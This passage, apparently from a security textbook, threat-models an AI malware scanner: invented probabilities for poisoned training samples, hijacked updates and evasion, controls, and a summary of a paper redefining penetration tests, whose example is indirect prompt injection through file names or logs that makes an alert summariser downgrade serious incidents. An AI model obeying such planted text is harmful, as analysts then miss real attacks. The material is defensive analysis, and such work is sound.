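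| Hijacked update | The author gains control of the release server (0.05), customers' scanners install a false update (0.9) | 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 |
| Evasion | An altered file gets past the model (0.4), the customer's machine has no second detector (0.5) | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |

Each number after the first in a path is the probability that a step succeeds if the earlier steps have succeeded. For instance, 0.3 is the chance that the new model accepts the malware if the samples are already in the archive. Without that condition, multiplying the numbers would not give the probability of the whole path.

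If the three paths are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is one minus the probability that all of them fail:

1 − (1 − 0.09) × (1 − 0.045) × (1 − 0.20) = 0.305

The team can use the same formula to compare possible improvements. If the company persuades half of the customers without a second detector to install one, the last factor in the evasion path falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the total falls to 0.218. Eliminating the hijacked update would reduce the total only to 0.272, and eliminating poisoning would reduce it to 0.236. Partly fixing the most likely path therefore reduces the total more than completely removing either of the others.

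The estimates are too uncertain to justify three decimal places. Nobody at the company knows whether the chance of losing control of the release server is 0.01, 0.05 or 0.15. At 0.01, the probability of the update path is 0.009, a tenth of the figure for poisoning, but at 0.15 it is 0.135, which is higher than the figure for poisoning. The team should repeat the calculation with low and high values, and spend time improving estimates only where better ones would change a decision.

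### When the paths share a cause

The evasion figure assumes that a second detector, where there is one, always catches the altered file. But another company may have trained that detector on many of the same samples. If it misses 60% of the altered files that get past the scanner, the last factor becomes

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8

The evasion path now has a probability of 0.32 instead of 0.20, which raises the total to 0.409. Installing more second detectors also helps much less, since halving the share of machines without one reduces the total only to 0.374.

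A single break-in can also connect attack paths that looked separate. Suppose the malware author has a 10% chance of getting into the company's development network. From there, they could relabel samples, reach the release server and study the model's weaknesses. The team might then replace each path's single probability with two, one for if the break-in happens and one for if it doesn't.

| Path | After a break-in | Without a break-in | Overall |
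|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned samples | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Hijacked update | 0.45 | 0 | 0.045 |
| Evasion | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Each path's overall probability is the same as before. For poisoning, it is 0.1 × 0.54 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.09. But the paths now tend to succeed or fail together. If they are independent given whether a break-in has occurred, the probability that at least one succeeds is 0.911 after a break-in and 0.184 otherwise. The weighted average is 0.257, lower than the original 0.305.

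This also makes the company less safe in one respect. The probability that all three paths succeed rises from 0.0008 under independence to about 0.016, almost twenty times as high. If the company faces a poisoned archive, a false update and a new evasion method at once, it may have no trustworthy version of the scanner left to send out.

The shared cause also changes which control is worth choosing. Preventing the break-in reduces the total from 0.257 to 0.184, while removing only the update path reduces it to 0.250, because an attacker who has broken in can usually succeed some other way. This comparison could not be made with the independent calculation, which had no term for the development network.

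### Severity

An adversary who evades the model may infect one customer, whereas a false update could infect every customer. The team therefore estimates how many machines each path would infect if it succeeded. These figures are also invented.

| Path | Probability | Machines infected if it succeeds | Expected number of infected machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 0.20 | 5 | 1 |
| Poisoned samples | 0.09 | 200 | 18 |
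| Hijacked update | 0.045 | 50,000 | 2,250 |

The order is now the reverse of the order by probability. It is also much less sensitive to errors in the estimates. The hijacked update would stay first unless its probability were below 18 ÷ 50,000, or 0.00036, which is less than a hundredth of the team's estimate.

An expected number doesn't show how bad the worst case is. The update scenario has an expected number of 2,250 infected machines, but the company will most likely see none, and otherwise up to 50,000, which could put it out of business. The directors may reasonably refuse that risk even if another path has the same expected number. Counting machines also leaves out what they do, so five infected machines in a hospital may matter more than 200 in an advertising agency.

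### Controls and their owners

Every control needs an owner, and the team should write down the risk that remains after the company adopts it.

| Path | Control | Owner | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned samples | Limit how much one source can contribute, and test each model on malware that the company collected itself | Training team | Many accounts that appear unrelated |
| Hijacked update | Require approval by two employees and a signature from a separate machine | Release team | Two dishonest employees, or a flaw in the signing program |
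| Evasion | Recommend a second detector trained on different data | Customer support | Customers who do not install one |
| Misleading summary | Show analysts the original alert beside the summary | Alert team | Analysts who read only the summary |

The limit on sources responds to the kind of coordinated upload seen in the VirusTotal case.

Some controls reduce severity without changing the probability. The company could send each update to 1% of machines and wait six hours before sending it to the rest. If it always noticed a false update in that time, a hijacking would infect at most 500 machines, and the expected number would fall from 2,250 to 22.5. The scanners would have to enforce the delay, because an intruder in control of the release server could otherwise skip it. A six-hour delay fits within the company's objective of updating 95% of machines in a day, but it leaves most customers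 without protection against the newest malware during those hours.

### Testing for violated objectives

A conventional penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system. The testers might look for a weak password on the release server and show that they could use it to replace an update. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, July 2026) argues that such tests are still necessary but no longer sufficient. It proposes that an AI system also counts as penetrated if an adversary can realistically make its models cause behaviour that violates one of the system's objectives, even if nobody has stolen a password or taken over a machine. The testers have to specify the adversary's access in advance.

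Their main example is an assistant for a team of security analysts, much like the scanner's summariser. An outsider uses indirect prompt injection in a web page, log entry or file name to make the assistant lower the priority of a serious incident, so the analysts never deal with it. The assistant has failed at its job, but there would be nothing to record in a report on compromised machines.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose six steps. Testers define the objectives, identify the model's behaviour that affects them, and find the places where an adversary could influence that behaviour. They then decide what will count as failure, run realistic scenarios, and report the evidence. The scanner's threat model already covers the first three steps. The objective is that a human analyst examines every alert about a serious infection within four hours, the relevant behaviour is setting the priority,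 and the malware author can influence it through a file's name.

The testers first run the scenario without planted text to see how often the model fails by itself. Suppose it sets too low a priority in 2 of 100 runs without the planted text and in 14 of 100 with it. The planted text then probably accounts for about 12 of the 14 failures. The record should include the versions of the model and system prompt, the randomness setting and everything the model looked up, because a change in any of these could change the result.

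Allahbakhsh and colleagues distinguish five outcomes, which keep testers from reporting every strange answer as an attack.

| Outcome | Example with the summariser |
|---|---|
| Confirmed penetration | Planted text repeatedly keeps a serious alert from reaching an analyst within four hours |
| Conditional penetration | This happens only when the model can look up earlier alerts |
| Behavioural susceptibility | The text changes the summary, but the alert still reaches an analyst in time |
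| Model failure without a security cause | The model misjudges an alert, and no adversary could have caused it |
| No penetration observed | None of the texts that the testers tried had an effect |

The last outcome is weaker evidence than it may look. If planted text works 5% of the time, 50 runs will still produce no failures in about 8% of tests (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). The number of runs needed depends on the possible harm. Allahbakhsh and colleagues leave the statistical standard and the scoring of severity as open problems.

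They also advise testers to treat human review as a control that can fail. An analyst who sees only the summary depends on the model the adversary has influenced. Showing the original alert alongside the summary gives the analyst independent evidence, but this only helps if they have time to read the alert. The scanner's testers should therefore measure what analysts do with misleading summaries as well as what the model writes.

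The proposal improves the scope of a test, but it depends heavily on how the company words its objectives. Almost any induced mistake would count as a penetration if an objective is as broad as "accurate summaries", while the most dangerous attack might not count if no objective covers priorities. The definition also fits thefts poorly. An intruder who copies customers' files from the training archive violates the company's privacy objective without changing any model's behaviour. Allahbakhsh and colleagues regard conventional penetration as a special case of their definition, but because of thefts like this, the company should keep a separate test for compromised machines and data.

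Their article is conceptual and reports no trials, so it provides no evidence that these tests find more problems than existing ones. Cunningham and Dotter describe a more practical tool, code that imitates prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot and lets defenders choose which model to test. When they wrote in May 2026, MITRE was still planning to release it publicly.

### When to revise the threat model

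The scanner's model changes every week, and a small team cannot rebuild its threat model that often. The team can run automated tests on each new version, using the company's own malware collection and the planted text for the summariser. The threat model needs a full review when the diagram or an assumption changes.

| Change | What the team should review |
|---|---|
| The company begins buying samples from another firm | Sources of poisoning, and that firm's own suppliers |
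| The supplier replaces the language model | All tests of the summariser, even if the prompt is the same |
| The summariser gets permission to close alerts | Severity of a misleading summary, and the OWASP list |
| Customers can add notes to alerts | A new way to plant text in the prompt |
| MITRE publishes a new ATLAS release | Whether a new technique fits any existing component |

Adding permission to close alerts barely changes the data flows, but an attack that previously delayed an analyst's review could now prevent it. Allahbakhsh and colleagues recommend testing changes to prompts, permissions and retrieved material before release, as well as changes to the model.

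### Whether threat modelling helps

There is little direct evidence that building a threat model this way makes AI systems safer. Research does show that practitioners need some kind of help. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) summarises two earlier interview studies. Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations and found that most machine learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems effectively. Boenisch and colleagues interviewed 72 participants and concluded that practitioners had low awareness of security and privacy threats because making things work took priority in their projects. Neither finding shows that a structured method would solve the problem.

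The closest study to the scanner example is the one by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues. They searched for threat modelling methods suitable for generative AI and reduced 337 candidate papers to eight. Their review lists six of these as evaluated through a case study, one through a proof of concept and one through a usability study, with no controlled experiment among them. They then applied three methods to a small firm's system, in which language models process customers' emails and help to write market reports:

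- the AI-as-a-Service framework, which organises STRIDE threats around data, model, environment and process;
- ADMIn, which organises attacks around datasets, models and inputs;
- ThreatFinderAI, a software tool that adds AI assets such as prompts to the diagram and draws on public catalogues, including ATLAS.

The researchers compared the results with OWASP's separate top ten list for language model applications. The methods identified different threats, so a company that used only one could have missed threats that another would have found. All of them gave limited support for some categories, particularly supply chains and security problems that involve people. The researchers examined only the processes that used generative AI and the flows into and out of them, which may have contributed to the limited support for supply chains. Comparing the results with a published list shows how many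 categories a method covers, but not whether the threats are real or whether the company became more secure.

Seven members of the firm's development team then rated each method on a six-point scale, for example on whether it had revealed threats they would otherwise have missed. They had read a report of the results but had not applied the methods themselves. Their ratings can show whether the output seemed useful, but give little evidence of how hard a team without researchers would find the work.

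*Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems* (Karagjaur, 2025) reports a completeness score of 0.93 out of 1 for a threat model applied to Mistral Small 3.1, a publicly available language model. The score measures how well the seven assets in the threat model matched the parts of the real system, and six matched fully. A threat model could get a perfect score and still miss most attacks on those assets. Karagjaur also tested one of the threats, using prompts meant to make Mistral Small 3.1 produce harmful answers. It did so for 78% of the applicable prompts without a safety measure and 70% with it. This is evidence that the threat is real and the safety measure weak, but the test did not compare analysts who used the threat model with analysts who did not.

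There are better experiments on STRIDE for ordinary software. According to Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, a study by Scandariato and colleagues concluded that the method takes a relatively long time and that analysts using it tend to miss real threats. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) describes what appears to be the same study more favourably, reporting that students achieved high precision (the share of reported threats that are correct) and high recall (the share of real threats that are found), but low productivity. Both summaries describe the work as slow.

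The choice of STRIDE version seems to matter little. Analysts can examine each element of the diagram separately or each interaction, meaning a data flow with its sender and receiver. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) reports that a controlled experiment by Tuma and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between these versions in precision, recall or productivity. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated the comparison for productivity and precision. Teams that examined interactions did somewhat better, but the difference was again not significant. Comparisons of other methods have also been inconclusive. In one experiment, analysts who drew attack trees, which break an adversary's goal into smaller steps, found more threats than those who wrote descriptions of misuse, but the difference was not significant.

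Practitioners tend to think threat analysis is worthwhile. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) cites interviews by Bernsmed and colleagues at four organisations that develop software in short cycles. The employees described several obstacles to using STRIDE but agreed that threat analysis leads to a more secure product. Their opinion is informed, but people who have spent days on an analysis may be inclined to think well of it. The controlled experiments counted the threats that people identified and did not measure whether the finished systems suffered fewer successful attacks.

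Mbaka and Tuma also point out that analysts have no accepted way to tell when they have finished, and spend time rechecking whether the threats they have listed are real. They designed an experiment in which participants try to identify the real threats in a list where half are false. Each participant gets a data flow diagram, advice from a language model, both or neither. A pilot with 41 master's students helped the researchers refine the design before a planned study with professionals. The experiment could show whether diagrams help people reject false threats, but not whether diagrams help them find missing ones, because participants work from a ready-made list.

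The scanner's company can roughly estimate how many threats it has missed by having two analysts work separately. Suppose one finds 12 real threats, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second analyst has found half of the first one's threats. If the second analyst has also found half of all the threats, there are about 20 in total. The two lists together contain 16, so about four are probably still missing. This estimate assumes that the analysts work independently and that every threat is equally easy to find. If both overlook the company's suppliers, for example, their lists will overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate will be too low.
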